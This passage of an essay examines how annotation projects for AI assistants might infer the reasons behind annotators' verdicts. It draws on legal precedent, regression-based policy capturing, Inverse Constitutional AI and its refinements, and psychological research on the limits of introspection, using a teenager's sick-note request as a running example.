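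Suppose a project does this with its annotators' votes to decline and gets a starting score of −2, with weights of 2.5 for D (misled reader), 1.2 for M (minor), 0.8 for I (another person's name), −0.7 for T (real illness) and −0.3 for L (low stakes). The sum for the sick note is 1.5, which matches the 82 votes out of 100. Without D, the sum falls to −1, and the formula predicts that 27% would decline. Without M the prediction is 57%, and without I it is 67%. D looks like the reason, because removing it is the only change that would leave a minority voting to decline. The project learns this without asking anyone about an altered case. It also doesn't have to decide in advance which outcome each fact favours, as the formal models of precedent require, because the sign of each weight shows this.

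However, almost all the evidence comes from other requests. Perhaps the word "school" made the 82 think of child protection, and they refused this boy because of his age, though they usually ignore a user's age. That would hardly change the weights, because his request is one among thousands.

### Supreme Court justices and London magistrates

Legal scholars had described the US Supreme Court's decisions on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, as a mess. Segal (1983), in *Predicting Supreme Court Cases Probabilistically*, suspected that they saw a mess because they studied the cases one at a time. He coded the facts of each case, such as where the police searched and whether they had a warrant. He used probit, a close relative of logistic regression, to fit weights to the Court's decisions from 1962 to 1981. The fitted model predicted 76% of the decisions correctly,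 and nearly all the weights had the expected sign. In an article with the same title, Segal (1984) concluded that the cases were much more orderly than scholars had believed.

One influential fact was whether the federal government was a party, as the Court treated it more favourably than the states. That preference may well have partly caused some decisions, but it could hardly be the ratio of any of them, since no judge would tell lower courts to approve a search because of who was defending it. Policy capturing is used to find causes, so it can identify factors that the decision-makers would never commit themselves to.

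The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found a simpler pattern in a 2003 study of English magistrates, who decide whether defendants get bail while they wait for trial. Observers recorded hearings in two London courts, and Dhami compared how well a weighted sum of all the cues and a short checklist predicted the outcomes. In one of the courts, the checklist's questions were whether the prosecution had opposed bail or requested conditions, then whether an earlier court had refused bail or imposed conditions, and then whether the police had. The first yes predicted a restrictive decision, and three noes predicted unconditional bail. The checklist was better at predicting decisions that Dhami had not used to build the two models.

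None of the three questions is about the alleged offence or the defendant. On the checklist, a settled home and a clean record cannot outweigh the prosecutor's objection, as enough favourable facts could in a weighted sum. Dhami concluded that the magistrates were largely passing the buck. If she is right, the operative reason for many refusals of bail was that someone else had already objected, which the law would not accept as a reason.

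### When different weights fit equally well

The magistrates may instead have considered the offence for themselves and reached the same conclusion as the prosecutor. Prosecutors presumably object more often when the charge is serious, so "follow the prosecutor" and "consider how serious the charge is" predict many of the same decisions. When two cues usually occur together, a record of decisions contains little information about which of them mattered.

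The same thing can happen to D and I. Suppose the requests in the project's data that mislead their reader are exactly those that borrow someone's name. The votes then determine only the sum of the two weights, 3.3. Every way of dividing 3.3 between them fits the recorded votes equally well, but the divisions lead to very different predictions for requests with only one of the two features.

| Weight of D | Weight of I | Sick note: share declining | Surprise party | Mother's dictated note |
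|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 82% | 55% | 27% |
| 1.65 | 1.65 | 82% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 82% | 18% | 67% |

Software usually returns one answer anyway. Ridge regression, a common technique, adds a penalty for the squares of the weights. Among these rows, that penalty is smallest where the two weights are equal, so ridge regression would choose the middle row whatever the annotators had in mind. New votes on a request that misleads without a borrowed name would show which row is right. If nobody can collect them, the whole range of rows is all that can honestly be reported.

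The problem is worse when there are more variables than cases. Segal describes a 1957 study by Fred Kort that applied 26 variables to 14 cases about the right to a lawyer, and a 1959 study by Glendon Schubert that fitted 20 variables to 13 search cases. With so many variables, infinitely many weightings fit every case perfectly, so nobody can tell from the fit which variables mattered. Schubert's formula correctly predicted all ten of the federal cases he had set aside to test it, but it failed in five of the six state cases.

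The shortage of cases is a more serious problem when looking for combinations of facts, because there are so many combinations. In 1968 Kort tried adding 253 products of variables, one at a time, to a formula for Connecticut compensation claims. Two improved it significantly, which he took as support for the idea that facts multiply each other's force. As Segal points out, chance alone should have produced more than two. At the usual 5% threshold, it would produce about 13.

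Segal also objected to how some earlier researchers had measured their cues. Schubert's variables included whether the Supreme Court found that the police had probable cause, which he could learn only from the opinion. The justices might have upheld a search because they thought there was probable cause, or they might have found probable cause to justify a decision they had already made. Segal's own model assumes that the justices rely on facts in the lower court's opinion, which is written before they decide. An annotation project would repeat Schubert's mistake if it waited until annotators had voted to ask them whether the school would be misled, and then treated their answers as facts of the case.

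### Comparing a court with language models

Weller and Barkett used policy capturing to compare the European Court of Human Rights with ten language models. They took 1,000 of the Court's decisions on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The Court had found a violation in half of them. A language model coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Weller and Barkett fitted one set of cue weights to the Court's decisions. They then had each model decide the cases from a structured profile, and fitted a separate set of weights to its decisions.

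The weights fitted to the Court's verdicts explain only part of what it did. Given one violation and one non-violation picked at random, the formula scores the violation higher 71.4% of the time (an AUC of 0.714), compared with 50% for guessing. The unexplained part depends on facts that nobody coded, on combinations of facts that a sum cannot represent, or on chance.

To compare the Court with a model, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

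cos θ = (β_court · β_model) / (‖β_court‖ ‖β_model‖)

The numerator is the sum, over all cues, of the product of each cue's two weights. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors, so only the proportions matter. The cosine is 1 if the proportions are identical, 0 if the lists are unrelated overall and −1 if they are exact opposites. It can be high even when the most important cue differs. For example, if a court gives two cues weights of 2 and 1, and a model gives them 1 and 2, the cosine is 0.8.

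The models' scores ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, both from the same company. Four of the ten scores were close to zero or negative, and the ranking did not follow price or general benchmark performance. When the prompt described the Court's cues as strong, moderate or weak indicators, eight of the ten models moved closer to the Court's weights, but the gain was statistically significant for only three. GPT-5.4-nano's score rose the most, by about 0.91. Weights inferred from verdicts can therefore be useful as instructions, even if they do not describe how the judges reasoned.

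Across the ten models and three kinds of prompt, models with weights closer to the Court's also agreed with more of its decisions (a correlation of 0.85). Weller and Barkett warn that the weights describe only 45 coded cues in a linear formula, and that a different list of cues could change the scores. They used ridge regression, which divides weight between cues that occur together. If the Court relied on one such cue and a model on the other, the fitted weights could still look alike.

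They repeated the exercise with five models and a well-known German dataset of consumer credit ratings, which they treat as a bank's past decisions. If the ratings instead recorded who later repaid, the weights would describe the borrowers rather than the bank's judgment. The fitted policy put about as much weight on sex and marital status as on housing or length of employment, and somewhat less on being a foreign worker. When the researchers told the models about this policy, the models relied more on the applicant's current account and the length of the loan, but not on sex or nationality. A project that recovers its annotators' weights may also find a reason it would be embarrassed to state, and would then have to decide whether the assistant should follow it.

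The European Court publishes its reasoning, so researchers can also check whether a model that predicts a verdict correctly gives the Court's reasons for it. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases and asked it to write an assessment and predict the outcome. Three senior law students compared its assessments of 22 cases with the Court's. They rated the assessments more comprehensive when the prompt set out an expert's step-by-step method (4.45 out of 5, against 3.95 with minimal guidance), but the predictions did not improve. With the expert's method, GPT-5.4 predicted 77% of the outcomes correctly, the same score it would have got by answering "violation" every time. Across the 60 rated assessments, quality was almost uncorrelated with whether the prediction was correct (0.08).

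That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Most ratings were 4 or 5, and the students agreed hardly more often than chance would predict from such similar scores, so any real relationship would have been difficult to detect. The comparison with constant guessing is more informative, because it shows that accuracy on these cases did not measure whether GPT-5.4 had understood them. In one case, a Turkish prisoner had been sent printouts and photocopies. In balancing the interests, the Court accepted the restriction partly because checking large numbers of loose pages would overburden the prison's staff, a practical point that GPT-5.4 missed.

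### Having a language model write the principles

Fitting weights requires a list of facts, which rarely exists for questions to a chatbot. A language model can read the cases and suggest what mattered. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, started from Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. They ran this in reverse. Given pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred, they looked for the constitution of at most *n* principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible. The method has five steps:

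1. Show a language model one pair and the recorded choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat for other pairs.
2. Group principles with similar meanings.
3. Keep one principle, chosen at random, from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each remaining principle to the pairs, recording whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant.
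5. Discard principles that do not help or that rarely apply (by default, to less than 10% of pairs). Rank the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keep the top *n*.

In the first step, a language model guesses the reason behind a single verdict, and it may produce a good justification that the annotator never considered. The later steps check whether that justification also predicts other people's choices, not whether it was the annotator's actual reason.

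Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on invented data with known reasons. They generated 30 choices from three arbitrary rules, including preferences for cats over dogs and for lemon ice cream over raspberry. The method often recovered principles close to the original rules. A language model given the recovered principles reproduced the choices much better than one that picked the response it judged best.

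Real preferences were harder to interpret. On human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, because it already knew what people tend to like. Its success there is therefore little evidence that the constitution contains the annotators' reasons. When the researchers reversed every recorded choice, GPT-4o reproduced about 66% of the reversed choices with a constitution and 27% without one, so it was using the principles. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance. Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data, which means it leaves things out and other constitutions could do equally well.

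Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found features statistically and used a language model only to name them. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, on these differences. It learned 32 features per dataset, of which about four on average were active for any pair. GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and described what distinguished the responses, for example "uses emojis". The researchers kept a description only if another model could use it to tell which response had more of the feature in up to 300 other pairs. They then fitted a logistic regression like the one for the sick note, adding the difference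 in length as a cue, to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning.

Using those few features, the regression ranked a preferred response above a rejected one with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a neural network trained directly on the choices. Some annotators in one dataset had explained their choices, so the features could also be checked against stated reasons. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features therefore capture some of what annotators mention, but a match with one of four features does not show that this feature decided the choice.

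Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the features they identified cause people's choices. In one dataset, responses that mentioned sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The researchers concluded that annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant material rather than environmentalism, because three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left and the prompts had little to do with the environment. Irrelevance and sustainability occurred together, as D and I did in the invented data, and the method found sustainability, which was easier to name.

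What a dataset can reveal also depends on how its responses vary. If both responses in every pair refuse, no analysis can show what annotators think about refusing. Likewise, the sick-note project could not show whether age affects the choices if all its users were 15. An alternative is to build the interpretable features into the system that learns from the choices, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. This makes it easier to trace why the system scores a response highly, but the annotator may have chosen that response for a different reason.

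### One list of principles, different verdicts

Suppose one of these methods produces three principles for the sick-note project: refuse to help mislead people, help users with genuine needs, and do not refuse over trivial matters. The boy's request falls under all three. Most of them favour helping, but if the one about deception takes priority, the assistant should decline. The list does not determine which answer is right.

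Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this gap matters. They separate three jobs that Inverse Constitutional AI can give to language models. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator (here a language model, not a person) decides which response each principle favours in each pair, and an executor combines these decisions into a verdict. The executor is usually a language model that receives the whole list, and nobody can see how it weighs one principle against another. They compared it with four explicit methods:

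- Majority vote counts the principles on each side.
- Priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training data.
- A decision tree asks a sequence of questions about the principles.
- LightGBM combines many small decision trees.

Each figure below is the percentage of human choices that a method reproduced on new pairs, averaged over all 18 combinations of three datasets and six sets of language models. "Refined" refers to an improved set of principles. Random guessing would score 50%.

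| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, the language model and majority vote gave the same verdict 73.4% of the time. Each pair has two possible answers, so when they differed, exactly one matched the annotator. The averages imply that both were right in about 49% of pairs, the language model alone in 15%, majority vote alone in 11% and neither in 24%. So for roughly one pair in four, the principles can support either verdict, depending on the method used to apply them.

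The language model's advantage also suggests that some of its accuracy does not come from the principles. Clifford and colleagues argue that the model can supply missing criteria and resolve conflicts using its own background preferences, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o needs no constitution to predict ordinary human choices. These preferences help predict the next verdict, but they make it harder to find out why people reached earlier ones, because the principles get credit for accuracy that comes from the model.

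An explicit method avoids that problem but requires someone to choose the form of the rule. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among *d* principles exactly, when *d* is odd. With 31 principles, that is 32,768 end points, whereas a priority rule needs only 2*d* + 1, or 63. A small tree fitted to verdicts will therefore tend to look like a priority rule even if the annotators were adding up many minor considerations. The same caution applies to Dhami's checklist model of magistrates' decisions, which is a priority rule. It predicted better than the particular weighted sum she compared it with, but a simple rule can predict well by approximating a more complicated process.

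The wording of a principle does not settle its meaning either. Clifford and colleagues had six language models apply the same sample of principles. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. One model agreed with itself on a second run 80.5% of the time. The models do differ, but most of the disagreement also appears when the same model is run twice. Averaging several runs would presumably remove some of it. Most of the six were small or older models, and stronger ones might agree more often.

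Different discoverers also produced constitutions that differed in meaning but reproduced the choices about equally well. The table of weights had the same problem, with numbers instead of words. A project that used one language model might conclude that its annotators cared about honesty, and with another model it might conclude that they cared about following school rules. Accuracy would give no grounds for choosing between the two.

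### Rewriting principles that fail

Many of the original principles were so narrow that they almost never applied, or so broad that they meant little. Clifford and colleagues' improved method, ICAI+, tested each candidate principle on up to 100 pairs. In most of their runs, it discarded a principle that applied to fewer than 2% of pairs or was right less than 55% of the time. It kept a principle unchanged if it was right at least 65% of the time. For each principle in between, the method collected examples where it succeeded and where it failed, and a language model rewrote the principle to fit both.

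For example, "decline if the user is a minor" would correctly predict the verdict on the sick note, but not on a pupil's request for help writing to a school counsellor about bullying. The language model might rewrite it as "decline if a minor asks for a text in an adult's name". Angluin's algorithm also learns from counterexamples, but it uses them to find combinations of facts that are provably sufficient, given reliable answers. A language model's rewrite has no such guarantee, and it goes back into the pool for testing.

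Refinement made the explicit methods more accurate and raised agreement between the language model and majority vote from 73.4% to 78.4% (each figure has a margin of error of about four points). The language model improved by only one point, which is also within the margin of error. By the same arithmetic as before, both executors still got about 24% of pairs wrong. Refinement therefore made the principles less ambiguous but did not help them explain the choices they had failed to explain before. Some of those choices probably have no general explanation, because annotators make mistakes and disagree with each other.

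The gain in agreement is still useful in practice. If majority vote and a language model reach the same verdict from the same principles, a reader can at least see how the principles lead to it. Where they differ, Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging the case so that people can revise the principles. The sick note case would probably be flagged, since the three principles in the example above lead to different verdicts under different executors.

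### How a principle differs from a ratio

A ratio must account for its own case, however much later courts narrow it, but a principle inferred from many verdicts need not fit any particular one. ICAI+ accepts a principle that is right in 65% of the pairs it applies to, so the principle can contradict up to 35% of those verdicts. If the sick note is one of them, the principle does not explain the refusal, even if it describes the other verdicts well.

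A principle that matches the verdict may not be the reason for it. Suppose annotators refused 1,000 requests to write in another person's name, 900 because someone would be misled and 100 because the user was a child. A principle about deception would summarise the set very well, and the odds would be nine to one that deception was the reason for a request chosen at random. But the boy is 15, and if most of the other users were adults, his age could easily be the likelier reason in his case.

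Exceptions affect a principle and a ratio differently. If annotators help with a surprise party, a principle against deception becomes slightly less accurate but still stands. If the same idea were the ratio of the sick-note case, the surprise-party verdict would contradict it. Because a principle can stand despite many such exceptions, it cannot oblige anyone to decide the next case in a particular way.

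A project can still use many verdicts to choose among the readings of one. For requests that the result model leaves open, fitted weights could indicate which of the seven readings of the sick-note verdict are more plausible, if the same kind of annotators gave the other verdicts and the data separate D from I. If age carried almost no weight in thousands of other cases, {M} would become unlikely, though still possible. The project should then record a probability, which later evidence can change, rather than a binding reason.

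Courts also infer principles from groups of decisions. In *Donoghue*, Lord Atkin argued that the earlier cases in which courts had found a duty of care must be instances of some general conception, which he stated as a broad rule. Later judges took the rule seriously because he had adopted it in an opinion as a ground for deciding the case, though they disputed how far it bound them. By contrast, annotators never see the sentence a language model writes about their verdicts. A project could show it to them, along with the verdicts it contradicts, and ask whether they would accept it as a rule for later cases.

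## Can people report the reason for their own verdicts?

The simplest way to find out why 82 annotators refused the boy's sick note is to ask them, though their answers could be wrong. Most would quickly give a reason that sounds sensible, but psychologists have found that people also do this when they are mistaken about what influenced them.

### Explanations that miss the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of small studies with roughly the same design. The researchers changed one part of a situation, measured whether the change affected people's responses, and then asked the participants what had influenced them.

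In one study, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the word pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third agreed that these had probably had an effect,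 but their answers did not match the real effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

A third study is closer to what annotators do. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Those who saw the cold version rated all three as more irritating. They said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had lowered the ratings. An annotator who dislikes the boy could make the same mistake. She might decide to refuse, judge the deception to be serious because of that decision, and then report its seriousness as her reason.

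Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they reached it. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only read descriptions of some of the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this account, people's explanations are right when the real influence is noticeable and is the kind of thing that usually has that effect.

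The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student could have been right that liking the box mattered more than the word pair. Critics later reanalysed a follow-up study by Nisbett and a colleague and found clear evidence that people had some access to their own mental processes.

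The three factors against the boy are all easy to notice and all plausible grounds for refusal, so annotators' reports about his case have a fair chance of being right. But a wrong report would be hard to spot. For example, an annotator who reacted mainly to the boy's age might write "it's dishonest", because that is the usual objection to forged notes.

### How well people know their own weights

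To check a judge's account of their own verdicts, a researcher can ask the judge to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then compare the answer with weights fitted to the judge's past verdicts. In 1971 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that people overestimate how much they rely on minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. For example, an annotator might give 40 points to deception, 30 to age and 30 to the borrowed name, even though she followed deception in almost every vote.

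Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty suspected that people seemed to know little about their own weights partly because the test asked them to divide up points. In a study published in 1989, students rated possible roommates and later tried to pick out their own weighting policy from a set fitted to different people's ratings. Far more of them succeeded than would have by guessing. People may therefore know more about their weights than they can express by dividing up points. An annotation project with many votes from each annotator could use the recognition test by showing each one several fitted policies and asking which is theirs.

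In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) criticised the older studies for assuming that everybody weighs and adds up all the cues. Many people use shortcuts, such as choosing by a single cue. In the new experiments, each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or between two films that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and compared it with the person's report.

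For homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films, the average was 0.57. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

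Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests that an outsider should be able to explain a choice as well as the person who made it. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each participant's choices to an observer and paying the observer according to how accurately they described the participant's weights and shortcuts. The participants still did better, although they were not paid for accuracy. Their reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. The result also surprised a group of 147 decision scientists, who had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the home studies.

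These findings are compatible with the stockings experiment. Shoppers don't think they are weighing an item's position on a table, but people choosing a home do think they are weighing its size. People seem to know a good deal about what they deliberately compare and much less about influences they would never have offered as reasons. Not knowing about those influences is a limited problem for anyone looking for a ratio, because "it was on the right" could not be one. The danger is that people moved by such an influence will report a respectable reason instead.

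The participants in the new experiments also had advantages that the sick-note annotators lack. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and had them make 100 similar choices before describing their general policy. The comparable question for an annotator is "How much does a user's age usually matter to you?" Asking "Why did you refuse this boy?" is harder to answer, and the answer is harder to check because researchers can't estimate weights from a single vote.

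### When people hold to a verdict without a reason

In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described interviews in which students judged stories the researchers had written to be offensive but harmless. In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, adult siblings, have sex once while travelling. They use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. An interviewer challenged every objection the students raised.

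Stanley and colleagues (2019) found that 20% of participants first said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable. That rose to 32% after participants failed to justify their objections, but the other 68% still condemned the behaviour. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. According to the teaching page *Moral Dumbfounding*, he also reported that a distracting task made people more dumbfounded without changing their judgements. That would make sense if finding reasons takes effort and reaching the verdict does not. But Haidt's original study was never published in a journal, so it is weak support for such an influential claim.

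*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) offers a simpler explanation, which is that many participants did not believe the siblings would come to no harm. When they objected that the relationship would damage the family, they were giving their actual reason, and the interviewer dismissed it because the story had ruled it out. In one of the new studies, with about 50 participants, only 14 had no supporting reason left once the researchers took such beliefs into account. Three of the 14 disapproved of the siblings, and only one maintained that disapproval in the stubborn, puzzled way Haidt had described.

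A sick-note annotator might likewise doubt that the boy was ill, even though he is ill in the case description. Her vote would then be no evidence of whether deception outweighs a real illness, because she never accepted that he was ill. Researchers couldn't detect her doubt from the votes alone, but they could from a written reason such as "he's obviously skiving". If a project deleted her reason because it contradicted the case description, it would lose its best evidence about her vote.

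She may also have understood the question differently from the people who wrote it. Some of Haidt's participants could have taken "is it OK?" as a question about what society accepts. Annotators who read "should the assistant write the note?" may be predicting what the company would allow. Asking for reasons can also reveal these differences in interpretation.

### Reasons for verdicts people never gave

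If people wrote their reasons from memory of how they reached a verdict, they should struggle to explain a verdict they never reached. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested this with a conjuring trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and the other half rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

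A paper slip covered part of the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed new statements underneath. The experimenter then asked them to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements now meant the opposite. For example, someone who had strongly agreed that mass surveillance ought to be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it ought to be permitted.

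Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, even counting people who said only later that something had felt wrong. 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but about a third of the reversals went uncorrected even when the original rating was 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

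Three raters then read the transcribed explanations without knowing which ones followed a reversal, and estimated each speaker's position on the same scale. Their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the ratings people had given for genuine answers, and at 0.71 with the reversed ratings for reversed answers. The invented explanations fitted their verdicts at least as well as the real ones did, so an annotation project cannot identify true reasons by keeping explanations that are clear and match the vote.

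Confidence may be a better guide than the reasons people give. In a later Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people who didn't notice that some of their answers had been reversed were still less confident in those answers than in their own. A project could record confidence alongside each reason, though low confidence has many other causes.

Hall and colleagues suggest that arguing for a position may help to create it, though they do not conclude that their participants had no real opinions. Without the debriefing, some participants might have gone on holding the view they had just defended. Hall and colleagues point out that if moral judgements came from strong gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong, so their results also count against a purely intuitive account like Haidt's.

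### What written rationales add to annotations

Developers often ask annotators for reasons because they want better labels. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), Tyler McDonnell and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge how relevant web pages were to a search query and to copy a short passage from the page that supported each rating. They collected about 10,000 judgements. Workers who had to supply a passage gave more reliable ratings and, once used to the task, took hardly any longer. The passages also let a reviewer check a rating quickly and see whether two workers who agreed had relied on the same text.

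The gain in quality doesn't show that the copied passage caused the rating. Having to find a passage probably makes workers read more carefully and discourages them from clicking at random. That would improve the ratings even if workers chose a rating first and then looked for a passage to support it. Which came first hardly matters to people building a search engine, since they want accurate ratings and will never apply a worker's reason to a different query.

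HateXplain, a dataset that Binny Mathew and colleagues published in 2021, contains about 20,000 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and those who chose hateful or offensive also highlighted the words that justified the label. Classifiers trained with the highlights showed less unintended bias against the groups that the posts mentioned. But the annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

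Highlighted text narrows down the possible reasons for a verdict but doesn't identify the actual one. Suppose several annotators highlight "sign it from my mum" in the boy's request. These words show that the note would carry another person's name and would mislead the school, and they suggest that the user is young. Any of these three factors could be the reason. The highlight also doesn't show how general the reason is. The annotators might object only to forged school notes, or to all forged letters.

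Recent preference projects, such as the 2026 deep-research dataset and OpenAI's 2025 exercise, collect reasons written in sentences instead. The explanations that Movva and colleagues checked matched the features active in people's choices more often than chance, but many did not. Written reasons are therefore informative, but not reliable enough to treat any particular one as established.

Asking for a dominant reason also hides verdicts that had more than one sufficient reason. An annotator who would have refused the boy for his age alone, or for the deception alone, has to name one and leave out the other. It would help to also ask her "Would this reason have been enough by itself?" and "Would you have helped if it had been absent?" Her answers would still be predictions about herself. When Nisbett and Wilson asked people how they would have responded to a changed situation, the predictions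 were often wrong, so a real vote on the altered case is better evidence.

### Giving a reason as making a commitment

A lawyer might reply that this psychology is irrelevant, because courts follow a precedent's ratio whether or not it accurately describes the judge's thinking. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one is committed, at least provisionally, to deciding other cases that fall under it in the same way.

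Suppose a librarian refuses to lend an atlas and doesn't say why. The next reader who asks for an old book has no basis for predicting her answer. If she says she refused "because the binding is fragile", she implies that other books with fragile bindings shouldn't be lent either. She can still lend one tomorrow, but people may fairly ask her what is different about it. This holds even if she really refused because she was about to close for lunch.

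This account explains why an opinion can bind even if it is a rationalisation, and why decision-makers sometimes prefer not to give reasons. A court that gives reasons makes law for disputes it has not seen, while a jury that gives none decides only the case before it. Sherwin describes Schauer's related worry that judges are poorly placed to make law for future disputes, because the one in front of them biases their view of the rest. Similarly, an annotator who has just read about a 15-year-old and his school could write a rule about deception without considering harmless cases such as surprise parties.

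On Schauer's account, the psychological evidence does not undermine judicial reasons, because their authority does not depend on whether they accurately report why the judge ruled as she did. If a judge went through what Hall's participants did, someone would swap her notes and she would publish a persuasive opinion for the side she had meant to rule against. The opinion's reasons would still have authority once the parties and other courts relied on it.

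Annotators' reasons have no such protection. If an annotator writes "because it would deceive the school" and next week votes to help with a surprise party, nobody will point out the conflict. Her name is not attached to either answer, the project may never contact her again, and the boy never received an explanation he could quote back to her. Her reason is as general as a judge's, but nobody can hold her to it. It can serve only as evidence of why she voted as she did, and the studies of self-report call that evidence into question.

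Judges also retire and die, but their reasons still bind colleagues who never agreed to them, because the court continues to exist and treats earlier opinions as its own. In the sick note case, the nearest equivalent to the court is the organisation running the project. It could publish a reason for the refusal, apply it to later requests and answer complaints when it makes an exception. The organisation would then have made a commitment in Schauer's sense, but it could have done so without consulting any annotators. The 82 votes would show that many people supported the outcome, not that they had agreed to the reason.

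A project that wants the annotators themselves to make the commitment could show each one her sentence together with a few cases it covers, including the surprise party, and ask whether she accepts the same answer there. If she doesn't, she can narrow the sentence, as a court narrows an earlier rule, and try again. She still wouldn't be accountable for later cases, but she would have seen some of what her reason implies before others rely on it. This adds several tasks to every verdict, so it is probably practical only for cases the project expects to use often.

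### Reasons before the verdict and after it

In both the stockings study and the reversed survey, people explained their answers after giving them. Asking for reasons first means the annotator has no verdict to defend, but it can change what she decides.

Asking people for reasons can change their verdicts. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only tasted and rated the jams broadly agreed with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler thought these students had concentrated on whatever was easy to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to fit. In the sick-note case, an annotator might similarly refuse partly because "forgery" is easier to write about than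 "he was ill and it hardly matters."

In law, people value the same effect when it improves verdicts. Katz and Zamir note that people expect writing reasons to make judges deliberate more and follow legal rules more strictly. Judges on appeal courts usually vote soon after the hearing, and one of them then drafts the opinion. Occasionally the drafter finds that the opinion "won't write", meaning that no acceptable argument leads to the agreed result, and the judges change their votes.

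Annotation projects could copy that sequence by recording a vote, then a written reason, and then a second vote. If an annotator changes her mind, the project learns that writing the reason affected her, and it can keep both votes. If she doesn't, the reason may still be a rationalisation, but she has had a chance to notice if it doesn't support her verdict. Haidt's interviews worked similarly, and the share of people who approved rose by 12 percentage points.

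Another technique from psychology is to have people say what they are thinking while they decide, without asking them to explain it. This avoids the plausible theories people may offer when asked "why". The transcript might show that an annotator noticed the boy's age first and never mentioned his illness. Recording and reading transcripts would cost far more than collecting votes, so a project might use them for a small sample, to check whether other annotators' written reasons resemble what people mention while deciding.

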